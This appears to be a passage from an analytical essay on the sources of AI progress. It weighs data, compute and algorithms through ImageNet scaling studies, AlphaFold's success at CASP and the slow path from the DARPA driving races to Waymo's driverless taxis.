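| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | less than 3 |

If breakthroughs come decades after the algorithms they use were invented, but soon after the right data become available, then a lack of data seems to be the bottleneck. Wissner-Gross suggested that building good datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

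The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only six cases and he chose them because they had succeeded. A fair test would also include datasets that led to no breakthrough, such as TinyImages. It had 80 million pictures in 2008, but they were only 32 pixels wide and most had the wrong label.

Wissner-Gross's choice of dates also favours his conclusion. He dates each algorithm by its earliest ancestor and some datasets by their latest version. GoogLeNet counts as a 25-year-old algorithm, dating from 1989, although its design was new in 2014 and the dropout it used was two years old. Watson's documents count as one year old because their last update was a year earlier. Counting from AlexNet instead of 1989 would cut GoogLeNet's algorithm lag to two years, shorter than its dataset lag.

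Two of the six cases hardly concern datasets. Deep Blue relied much more on fast search than on its collection of grandmaster games. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games for the program to play, so it belongs with simulators. Excluding both barely changes the averages but leaves only four cases.

A deeper problem is that people build datasets when a field is nearly ready to use them. ImageNet needed billions of photographs on the web, search engines to find them and a marketplace of workers to check them. Processors also got faster in the same years. A similar table for hardware would probably show short lags too, because breakthroughs usually use recent machines. Short lags show which ingredients arrived last, and several can arrive at about the same time.

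The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports a more direct example from the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros. Around 2001, three face-detection algorithms performed about equally well. According to Efros, the real advance came from realising that programs also needed examples of images without faces. This is one researcher's account, but it holds algorithm quality roughly constant, unlike the table of lags.

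### What more labels add

Experiments that vary the number of images give a better measure of what data contribute. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used 300 million images from Google's internal collection. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. The team trained a network on these images and then on ImageNet, and compared it with one of the same design trained only on ImageNet. Accuracy on the first guess rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, so about 250 times as many images removed only one error in 13.

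Longer training might have improved the results further, because after two months on 50 GPUs the network had gone through the images four times instead of the planned ten. The extra images also helped a larger network more. In a related task, finding objects in photographs, they improved a 152-layer network by 3 points and a 50-layer one by 1.9. Across several tasks, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount.

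Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, fitted a slightly different curve to image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling:

E = a · m^(−b)

E is the error, m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants for the task. The measured values of b ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data when b is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when b is 0.07.

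Better network designs lowered a but left b unchanged. A design that removes a fifth of the errors therefore helps as much as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, about 2 when b = 0.35 and 24 when b = 0.07. The factor is larger when b is smaller because extra data then reduces errors more slowly.

The curve has limits at both ends. With very few examples, a network does little better than guess, and with very many, it approaches a level of error that more data cannot reduce. The poor results with few examples may partly explain why large networks did not succeed until there was a dataset of ImageNet's size. Between these limits, error is quite predictable. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) extrapolated from networks with a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on an eighth of the photographs, and predicted error on ImageNet to within about 5% of its actual value.

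### Progress on a fixed set of photographs

The contest's training set did not change after 2012. Sun and colleagues point out that even ResNet, which beat the human error rate of 5.1% in 2015, learned from the same million or so images. The dataset made it possible for machines to cross the human range on ImageNet, as AI Impacts measured it, but the labelled data did not grow during the crossing, so its speed had other causes.

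ImageNet also shaped what counted as human-level performance. The contest included 120 breeds of dog, and Li and Deng list fine distinctions like these among the main sources of human error.

A related contest in object detection makes it easier to separate the effect of data from that of methods. The winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 points between 2013 and 2014, and the organisers also enlarged the training set. Russakovsky and colleagues compared systems before and after each change. The larger training set added 3.7 points to one unchanged system and 3.1 to another. Adding the classification photographs raised scores by a further 1.3 to 3.4 points. If these effects add up, the extra data account for at most about a third of the 21-point rise. The Amsterdam team gained 5.8 points from a better method alone. But many of the newer detectors started from networks already trained on ImageNet's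 labelled photographs, so part of the gain from methods also relied on labels.

### How much less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% with five guesses, and calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs processed. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. Together, the two improvements made training a network to AlexNet's accuracy about 480 times cheaper.

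Much of the saving in computation came from models learning more on each pass through the photographs. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much computation. The earlier GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took about 2.6 times as much computation as one of AlexNet's.

The gain of 44 would have been 30 if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. The true gain could also be larger than 44, because nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's level quickly. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier methods.

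The algorithmic gain also appears larger when the target accuracy is harder to reach. Suppose an old network levels off at 80% accuracy, however much compute it gets, and a new one at 90%. At a target of 60%, the old network might need four times as much compute as the new one. At 79% it might need a thousand times as much, and at 85% no amount would be enough, so the gain would appear infinite.

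Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how the halving time changes with the target accuracy, now counting only a network's first guess. It was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84% and 0.67 at 88%. They describe this as a tenfold difference, but nearly all of it comes from the step between 84% and 88%, which was near the limit of what any network could then do. Hernandez and Brown had also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet, and found a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. Hernandez and Brown's result is therefore fairly stable for moderate targets, but we can infer little from it about the best networks of a given year.

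### Dividing the credit

To avoid choosing a single target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to the published results of more than a hundred networks. It gives the accuracy on the first guess as

P = σ(C) · σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · t + 0.154 · ln(compute)

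D = 1.783 + 0.019 · t + 0.063 · ln(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. The terms with t represent better algorithms, which get better results from the same compute or the same images.

For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so P = 0.71 × 0.86 = 0.61, close to its actual accuracy of about 63%. Starting from there, the formula gives:

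- 62% with ten times the images
- 66% with ten times the compute
- 73% with five years of better algorithms

Because the effects of images and compute multiply, the scarcer one limits the result. Even with unlimited compute, a 2012 network could not exceed 86% accuracy on ImageNet's photographs, so more images become valuable once compute is plentiful.

The order of the changes affects how much credit each one gets, as it did in SAT-solving. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. For hardware's shares of 20% and 70% in SAT-solving, this would give 45%. Some of their results for pairs of networks were:

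| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

The summary *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) rounds the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, but the plausible range is 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

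The 10% for data reflects only the effect of changes in the data. AlexNet and ResNet-50 used the same photographs, so data accounts for none of the measured improvement between them, although neither network could have learned without those photographs. When later networks such as ViT-e used much larger collections, the share for data rose to as much as 28%.

The estimated share for algorithms also has a weakness, because the formula counts any improvement that comes with the calendar year as algorithmic and assumes a constant pace. There were also too few networks to estimate the effect of data well, and the estimates became stable only after Erdil and Besiroglu added assumptions about plausible values. They found no clear sign that better algorithms reduced the number of images needed. Most of the algorithmic gain came from using compute more efficiently.

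### Vision after hand-made labels

The supply of hand-labelled photographs no longer limits progress in general image recognition. Companies first replaced careful labels with cheap ones. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used nearly 3 billion images with noisy, partly automatic labels. A network trained on them did better than one trained on 300 million, even before it had seen 300 million images. In the same year, OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their captions, and matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

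Other systems, such as DINO, learn from images alone. DINO trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that it reached 80.1% on ImageNet when researchers used labels only to train a final layer. Sun and colleagues' fully supervised network reached 77.5%, though DINO also had a newer design.

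A successor, *DINOv3* (2025), shows that people still have to choose the images well. After a short training run on unselected web images, the network scored 84.8% on ImageNet. Grouping similar images to select a more balanced set raised this only to 85.4%, but it raised accuracy at identifying species from 70.1% to 81.3% and the score for finding matching photographs of Paris from 63.3 to 85.2.

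Image features learned without labels are also useful for controlling robots. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) found that robot arms controlled with DINOv3's image features did as well as or better than arms using a network trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 had also learned from far more images, so the two networks differed in more than their use of labels.

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) is subtitled *Human Annotations Remain Indispensable*, and for some purposes that is still true. Even DINO needed labels to connect what it had learned to ImageNet's category names, and researchers needed them to measure its accuracy. But far fewer labels are now enough, because the network has already learned most of what it needs from images that nobody labelled.

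## Protein structure: an industrial team enters a field with a shared test

Measuring the structure of one protein can take months or years of laboratory work, while labelling a photograph takes seconds. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in a cell. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is much easier to find than the shape. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) reports about 200 million known sequences but only about 180,000 measured structures. Biologists have therefore tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence.

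The main alternative to predicting a protein's structure is measuring it in a laboratory, so the problem has no human range in the usual sense. It is still a good test of whether the arrival of a well-funded team can cause a fast crossing. Academic groups had worked on the problem for decades before DeepMind entered their main contest in 2018. DeepMind's second entry, in 2020, largely solved the problem for single proteins.

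### A public database and a blind contest

Laboratories deposit the structures they measure in the public Protein Data Bank. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, after decades of work, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. But even a few structures helped with prediction, because related proteins usually have similar shapes. In 1969 researchers built a wire model of a milk protein by altering the known structure of a related protein from egg white. When two sequences are more than half identical, this method can be accurate to about 1 ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre and less than the width of a carbon atom. Below 30% identity, it becomes unreliable.

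The field's other asset was CASP, a contest that academics founded in 1994 and have held every two years since. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe how it works:

1. Laboratories that have just measured a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the protein's sequence and keep the structure private.
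2. Entrants usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Automatic servers have 72 hours.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures and publish all the results.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If a prediction places 50% of them within 1 Å, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, it scores 77. Random predictions score about 20, and a score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Measurement errors make scores much above 90 hard to interpret.

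A blind test lets a newcomer prove itself at once, because entrants cannot tune their programs to unpublished answers and everyone works on the same proteins. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who entered his own program in 2018, wrote that DeepMind's results would have been much less convincing outside CASP (AlQuraishi, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, 2018). He later considered whether the proteins in the 2020 contest had been unusually easy, but the organisers had found them harder than those of the previous few contests (AlQuraishi, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, 2020).

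### The scores before and after

The best scores on proteins with no useful template hardly changed for roughly ten years before 2012, then began to rise. The blogger automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, puts the leading score at about 40 in 2016 and 58 in 2018, when DeepMind won with its first system, AlphaFold. AlQuraishi estimated that this gain was 1.8 times the average of recent contests, and that the second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, had made almost exactly an average gain. On these figures, about 10 of the 18 points were ordinary progress and 8 were DeepMind's addition. The split is rough because the average comes from only a few contests and the proteins change each time.

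The 2020 result was much further from the trend. AlphaFold 2, an almost entirely new system, had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. On the hardest proteins, the best predictions from any group scored a little over 60 in 2018 and, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, about 85 in 2020. They judged about two-thirds of the best predictions across all targets to be as accurate as experiments.

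*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Two years earlier, AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s.

### What AlphaFold 2 added

Both AlphaFold systems relied on an idea that academic groups had developed. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes as well, so such pairs tend to change together over evolution. A program can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species, look for these paired changes, and infer which parts of the chain lie close together.

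The first AlphaFold reduced each alignment to statistics about pairs of amino acids, and a convolutional network turned these into predicted distances. A separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted the distances. AlphaFold 2 goes from the alignment to the positions of the atoms within one network:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for measured structures of related proteins, but can do without them.
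2. The network processes the alignment together with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network work out which parts of its input are relevant to one another. Over 48 rounds, the alignment updates the table and the table updates the alignment.
3. When the network updates the entry for two amino acids, it also considers their relations to a third. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart.
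4. A second part of the network gives each amino acid a position and orientation in space, then refines them.
5. The program feeds its result back into the network, making four passes in all.

Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error in the final structure, so the early stages learn whatever helps the last one. A system that learns only to predict distances may produce a set of distances that no three-dimensional shape can satisfy.

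DeepMind also used the network to make more training data. A first version predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, most without a measured structure, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and the rest from the Protein Data Bank. As in self-play, the system generates training examples, but there are no rules for checking whether a predicted structure is right, as there are for deciding who won a game. The team had to rely on the network's estimate of its own accuracy instead.

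Training one model took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The whole project used several times that much computing, because DeepMind needed an earlier model to produce the extra data and entered five models. AlQuraishi considered the total large by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem.

DeepMind also used a lot of computation on each prediction, between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days. Much of this was unnecessary. Jumper and colleagues later dropped a step that averaged repeated runs, which made the network eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Thompson and colleagues' regression on five protein systems implies that an eightfold cut in compute should have lowered accuracy by about six points.

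### How much came from data and how much from design

New measurements of protein structures cannot explain the jump in accuracy between 2018 and 2020. AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures released by the end of April 2018, months before the first AlphaFold won. It could use newer structures as templates, but it also did well on proteins that had no template.

The collections of protein sequences had grown, and DeepMind and a collaborator in Seoul assembled one with 2.2 billion sequences, including many that researchers had recovered from soil and seawater. Several other contest teams used it too. When Jumper and colleagues repeated the 2020 predictions without it, the average score fell by only 0.4 points. Removing another large collection, MGnify, instead lowered the score by 0.7 points. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, so each could largely make up for the absence of the other. Most proteins'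 scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 adds little.

Even the loss of 6.1 points is small compared with the gain of more than 20 points on the hardest proteins since 2018, so most of that gain came from the design and training of the network. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy.

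For *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta, AlQuraishi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it to the same accuracy. They then varied the number of measured structures directly, in shorter training runs on parts of the data. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a prediction reproduces distances within the protein. They all come from the same set of nearly 200 recent structures.

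| Training structures | Score |
|---|---|
| All, about 132,000, with full training | 0.90 |
| All, early in training | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 |
| 6,400 from a tenth of the known fold types | 0.68 |
| 2,000 from a twentieth of the known fold types | 0.57 |
| 15,400 made up mainly of helices | 0.69 |
| 21,100 made up mainly of flat sheets | 0.71 |

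Training on about 8% of the structures gave results close to those from the full set at the same stage of training. Variety mattered more than number, since 1,000 random structures gave better results than 2,000 of only a few types.

The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 structures, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 CASP contest. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design needs a hundredth of the data. That probably overstates the saving in data, because the two scores come from different proteins. OpenFold's test proteins came from CAMEO, a continuous blind test whose targets AlQuraishi described in 2018 as often too easy, while CASP's organizers look for hard ones.

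Measured structures may also have mattered more than OpenFold's results with 1,000 structures suggest. OpenFold still had millions of sequences to compare, and sequence alignments contain a lot of information about structure. Early programs inferred contacts from them without training on any measured structures. The experiment also started from a finished design, which DeepMind had developed with the whole database available for training and testing.

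The network's ability to go beyond its training data also has limits. Some proteins can take more than one shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes how Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes. The retrained network predicted 57% of them correctly, but consistently did poorly when a protein's shapes differed greatly.

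### Why academic groups fell behind

In the 2018 contest, about ten people at DeepMind beat dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total. AlQuraishi called this an indictment of academic science and blamed much of the defeat on the many groups that kept new methods to themselves until each contest was over. As a result, the field shared its discoveries only once every two years.

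In the 2018 contest, for example, Jinbo Xu's group had a network that predicted distances between amino acids, but used a simple program to turn them into a structure. Zhang's group had a much better program for building structures, but gave it only predictions of which amino acids touched. AlQuraishi thought a combination of Xu's network and Zhang's program might have rivalled AlphaFold. People at DeepMind could share such ideas with one another at any time.

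The company had also brought expertise from the field into its team. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, the paper by Senior, Evans and colleagues on the first AlphaFold system, lists among its authors David Jones, who had helped develop one of the early methods for finding paired mutations.

Academic methods were also improving before DeepMind arrived. According to AlQuraishi, the gain between the 2014 and 2016 contests was about as large as DeepMind's in 2018 but made few headlines. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a university group came third of 98 in 2018 by using a deep network to predict distances. By 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and even automatic servers performed about as well as the best entrants of 2018. But some of this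 later progress was due to DeepMind, because it had explained the first AlphaFold in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

The response to AlphaFold 2 was faster still. At the 2020 conference DeepMind gave only an outline, from which Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, took five ideas:

- working from the full alignment instead of summary statistics
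- using attention instead of convolution
- passing information back and forth between the sequences and the table of pairs
- refining the positions of atoms directly in space
- training the whole system from sequence to structure

The group, based at the University of Washington, tried different combinations and built RoseTTAFold. It was running in CAMEO by mid-May 2021, less than six months after the conference, and did better than every other server there in its first five weeks. It also beat the other leading methods on the proteins from the 2020 contest, except AlphaFold 2, which was more accurate. The papers on RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 came out on the same day in July.

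RoseTTAFold is good evidence that a university laboratory had enough computers and skill to come close to DeepMind's accuracy once it knew what to build. It is weaker evidence about how soon academics would have found the design themselves, because the Washington group already knew that very high accuracy was possible and which ideas had worked. It could therefore avoid much of DeepMind's trial and error.

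AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast implies that DeepMind saved the field seven years or more. That may be an overestimate, since academics were already working on several of the methods needed. AlQuraishi had built a system trained end to end, from sequence to structure, and had spent two years on networks that work directly with atoms in space. It seems likely that DeepMind saved the field several years, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

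### Compute, engineers and time without papers

Compute is the easiest to measure of the differences between well-funded teams and university groups. OpenFold's main training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 47 days on 44 GPUs. But the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, less than a day and a half on the same machines. A university with a good cluster could therefore have tested a promising design.

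Testing hundreds of designs would have been much harder, and AlQuraishi doubts that DeepMind would have found even the first AlphaFold's simple method without the means to try many ideas quickly. Baek's academic team had too little computer memory to train on large proteins whole, and lists hardware as one possible reason why RoseTTAFold fell short. According to *OpenProteinSet*, OpenFold's makers used DeepMind's trained network to produce the extra training structures because doing everything from scratch would have cost too much.

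Engineers may have mattered more. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to the engineering of its network. University laboratories had almost no software engineers on competitive salaries, and their students and junior researchers left after a few years. DeepMind employed experienced people who could work on the same system for years. The short description of AlphaFold 2 for the contest lists 18 joint first authors, and sharing credit that widely would do little for most academic careers.

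Academic careers depend on a steady series of papers with a clear individual contribution. A researcher gets less credit for improving part of a colleague's program than for publishing a separate one, even if the joint program would be better. DeepMind's team could spend two years on a single system and judge it only by its final score. AlQuraishi also sees a drawback in this, because other researchers never learn about most of the ideas such a team tries and abandons, some of which might have been useful elsewhere.

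RoseTTAFold suggests that by 2020 the main obstacle for the best university groups was finding the design. More machines, better engineers and no need to turn each attempt into a paper all help with that, because they let a team try more ideas. University groups had beaten poker professionals without a company behind them, so industrial organisation is not always necessary. AlQuraishi also gives more credit to the particular people on the AlphaFold team than to DeepMind as an organisation, and one team's success cannot show how much each contributed.

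### Choosing problems that look ready

DeepMind chose protein structure deliberately. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said that the company prefers well-defined problems with clear measures of success. CASP ranked prediction methods every two years, and the Protein Data Bank provided examples to learn from. AlQuraishi adds that by the late 2010s the problem had become almost entirely one of machine learning, which was DeepMind's speciality.

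Such choices make industrial teams look more powerful than they are. Suppose academics would solve ten problems in three years each and ten others in thirty years each. A company takes on only the first ten and solves each in a year. It saves two years per problem, but comparing its time with the academics' time on the other ten would suggest a saving of 29.

Drug companies had long had the money to work on this problem, and they had more use for protein structures than Google did. For some families of proteins, their private collections rivalled the public database. Yet AlQuraishi found that they had spent almost nothing on general methods for predicting structures. DeepMind's contribution depended on its decision to work on the problem and its expertise in deep learning, as well as its budget.

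The structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, was a problem less ready for AI than protein structure. CASP added RNA structures in 2022, giving them the same kind of blind test as proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 contest, predictions for single proteins had hardly improved since 2022 because most were already about as accurate as measurement allows. For RNA, nearly all predictions were poor when no related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. DeepMind's newer system, AlphaFold 3, was less accurate than the best entrant, which combined deep learning with a traditional method.

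Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the failure on RNA is a shortage of measured structures. The Protein Data Bank held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues counted them. But OpenFold made useful predictions after training on 1,000 protein structures, so the shortage alone may not explain the failure. RNA is also held together by different interactions than proteins are, which may make its structure harder to predict.

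## Self-driving cars: prizes and money without a quick result

Driving had much of what drew DeepMind to protein structure, including a clear goal and a famous public contest. It also attracted Google, one of the world's richest companies, but progress was far slower. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, at first only in Phoenix.

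### Three races

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held three contests for vehicles that drive themselves.

| Year | Course | Prizes | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | 15 | none |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | 23 | 5 |
| 2007 | 60 miles in a mock city | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 11 | 6 |

The best vehicle in the first race covered 7.5 miles, about 5% of the route, according to DARPA (2014). Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a similar course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, but the median vehicle stopped after 26 miles. FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007) describes a 2007 course with stop signs and traffic circles, where all the vehicles drove at once among other traffic. Route Fifty's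 *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that Carnegie Mellon University won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech.

The races show how a prize can focus research. DARPA set the goal but not the method, so the 195 teams that applied in 2005 took very different approaches. The fixed date forced teams to have a working vehicle by then. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the format also rewarded complete systems, whereas much earlier research had dealt with single components. Before the 2005 race, DARPA staff visited 118 teams and tested each vehicle on the same kind of 200-metre course. The teams had to publish papers on their designs, so rivals could learn from one another. CASP had given protein researchers a similar shared test.

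DARPA described the 2005 contest as largely a software race, because every vehicle was mechanically able to finish. Stanford's team of about 50 people had formed 15 months earlier and had a rough version of the whole system driving within five months. Its car was an ordinary Volkswagen with laser range finders on the roof and six computers in the trunk.

The races also brought together people who later built the industry. Google put Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, in charge of its project, and New Equipment Digest reports that all of his first hires had taken part in the 2007 race. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, had worked on a self-driving pickup for the 2004 race as a student, according to Shift Magazine (2019). Google could still pay for the work in 2009, when carmakers were cutting research budgets because of the recession and General Motors, the main sponsor of the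 Carnegie Mellon team, filed for bankruptcy protection.

### Do prizes speed up research?

Nobody knows how quickly the field would have developed without the races, and DARPA concedes that their effect is hard to quantify. Research on other prizes helps only a little. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a literature review by Williams, found very little evidence that compared a prize with what would have happened without it. Challenge Works (2026), which designs prizes and so has an interest in their success, still says that robust evidence is lacking.

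*Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), one of the better studies, examined awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. The prizes drew many more competitors and improved the quality of patents at the time. The effect was clearest when prize categories followed a strict rotation, which left the society little room to choose fields that were already advancing. Inventors switching from other work explained only part of the gain. Medals were particularly effective, so money was not the only attraction.

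Prizes can also draw in far more money than they pay out. Challenge Works reports that teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. That helps the sponsor, but several teams may pay for the same work.

One objection is that sponsors choose goals that are already within reach. The 2004 result seems to contradict this for DARPA, since no vehicle got anywhere near the finish. But a new team then needed only 15 months to win with a standard car and mostly existing sensors, so the main parts must have been available already, and teams still had to combine them and write good software. The races probably sped up that work, but it is much less clear that they sped up the work that came afterwards.

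Prizes may also fail to attract the most valuable inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of awards by the Royal Society of Arts in London between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of goods with a ready market usually took out patents instead of seeking prizes. Google's investment fits this pattern, because the possible market for driverless taxis was worth far more than any DARPA prize.

A prize may also reward a demonstration that is a long way from a usable product. DARPA's races required only that a vehicle complete one course on one day. Williams describes a prize with a further condition, the $30 million that American electric utilities offered in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical requirements within a year, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Whirlpool never received the prize.

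### From 60 miles to 300,000

A 60-mile race can establish little about a vehicle's reliability. If a vehicle makes a run-ending error once every 100 miles on average, and these errors occur at random, its chance of completing 60 miles is e^(−0.6), or 55%. In 2007, six of the eleven finalists finished, which is also 55%.

American drivers are far more reliable. According to Waymo, 3.3 vehicles are in police-reported crashes for every million miles driven, or one in about 300,000 miles. A vehicle that failed every 100 miles would have to become about 3,000 times more reliable to match this. The comparison is rough, since a vehicle that gets stuck in a race has not necessarily crashed, but the gap helps explain why success in 2007 did not lead to a taxi service in 2010.

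Occasional failures matter much more in driving than in most of the other domains. A chess program that loses 40 games in 100 is still the stronger player, and a program that mislabels one photograph in 50 is better than people at ImageNet. Even a poor driver gets through nearly every mile safely, because driving is easy most of the time. Much of the danger lies in rare situations, such as another car running a red light just as the view is blocked. A system can therefore handle 99.9% of miles well and still be much too dangerous to use.

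### How many miles prove a lower death rate

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. Their human benchmark, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The simplest case is a fleet that has no fatal crashes at all:

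1. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths in n miles is 1.09 × n / 100 million. Call this number m.
2. If deaths occur independently, a fleet no safer than human drivers has a probability of e^(−m) of getting through those miles without one.
3. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%, which requires m to be about 3.
4. The fleet therefore needs 3 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million.

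If one person dies during the driving, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that the most any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles.

Small safety improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 44. Chance typically moves the fleet's number up or down by its square root, which is between six and seven deaths. The expected gap is just large enough for 95% confidence, so the fleet would have only about an even chance of passing that test. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about three chances in four of being shown to be safer within 435 million miles.

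Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 100 million of them in the first half of that year. At that pace, driving 5 billion miles would take 25 years. The company says it still has too few miles to judge its death rate separately. The national benchmark is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's crash comparisons cover city streets.

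Minor collisions are frequent enough to measure much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of less severe events. Developers could therefore track their progress, but only on the least serious collisions.

### Why practice is hard to get

A self-driving car cannot learn from millions of crashes on public roads the way AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of harmless losses in practice games. During testing, a person sits ready to take over, which prevents accidents, but when that person brakes, nobody sees what the software would have done next. Waymo's engineers simulate the missing seconds to estimate whether there would have been a collision.

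A simulator can reproduce a car's brakes and the layout of a street quite well. People are harder to simulate because the rules of the road do not determine what they will do, a problem that also limited self-play in Diplomacy. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic with new driving software. But if the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind it won't react and may hit it, while a real driver might have slowed down. Programmers can write rules for how simulated drivers react, but then the car learns to cope with those rules. If it trains against copies of itself, it may settle on habits for merging or giving way that human drivers don't share.

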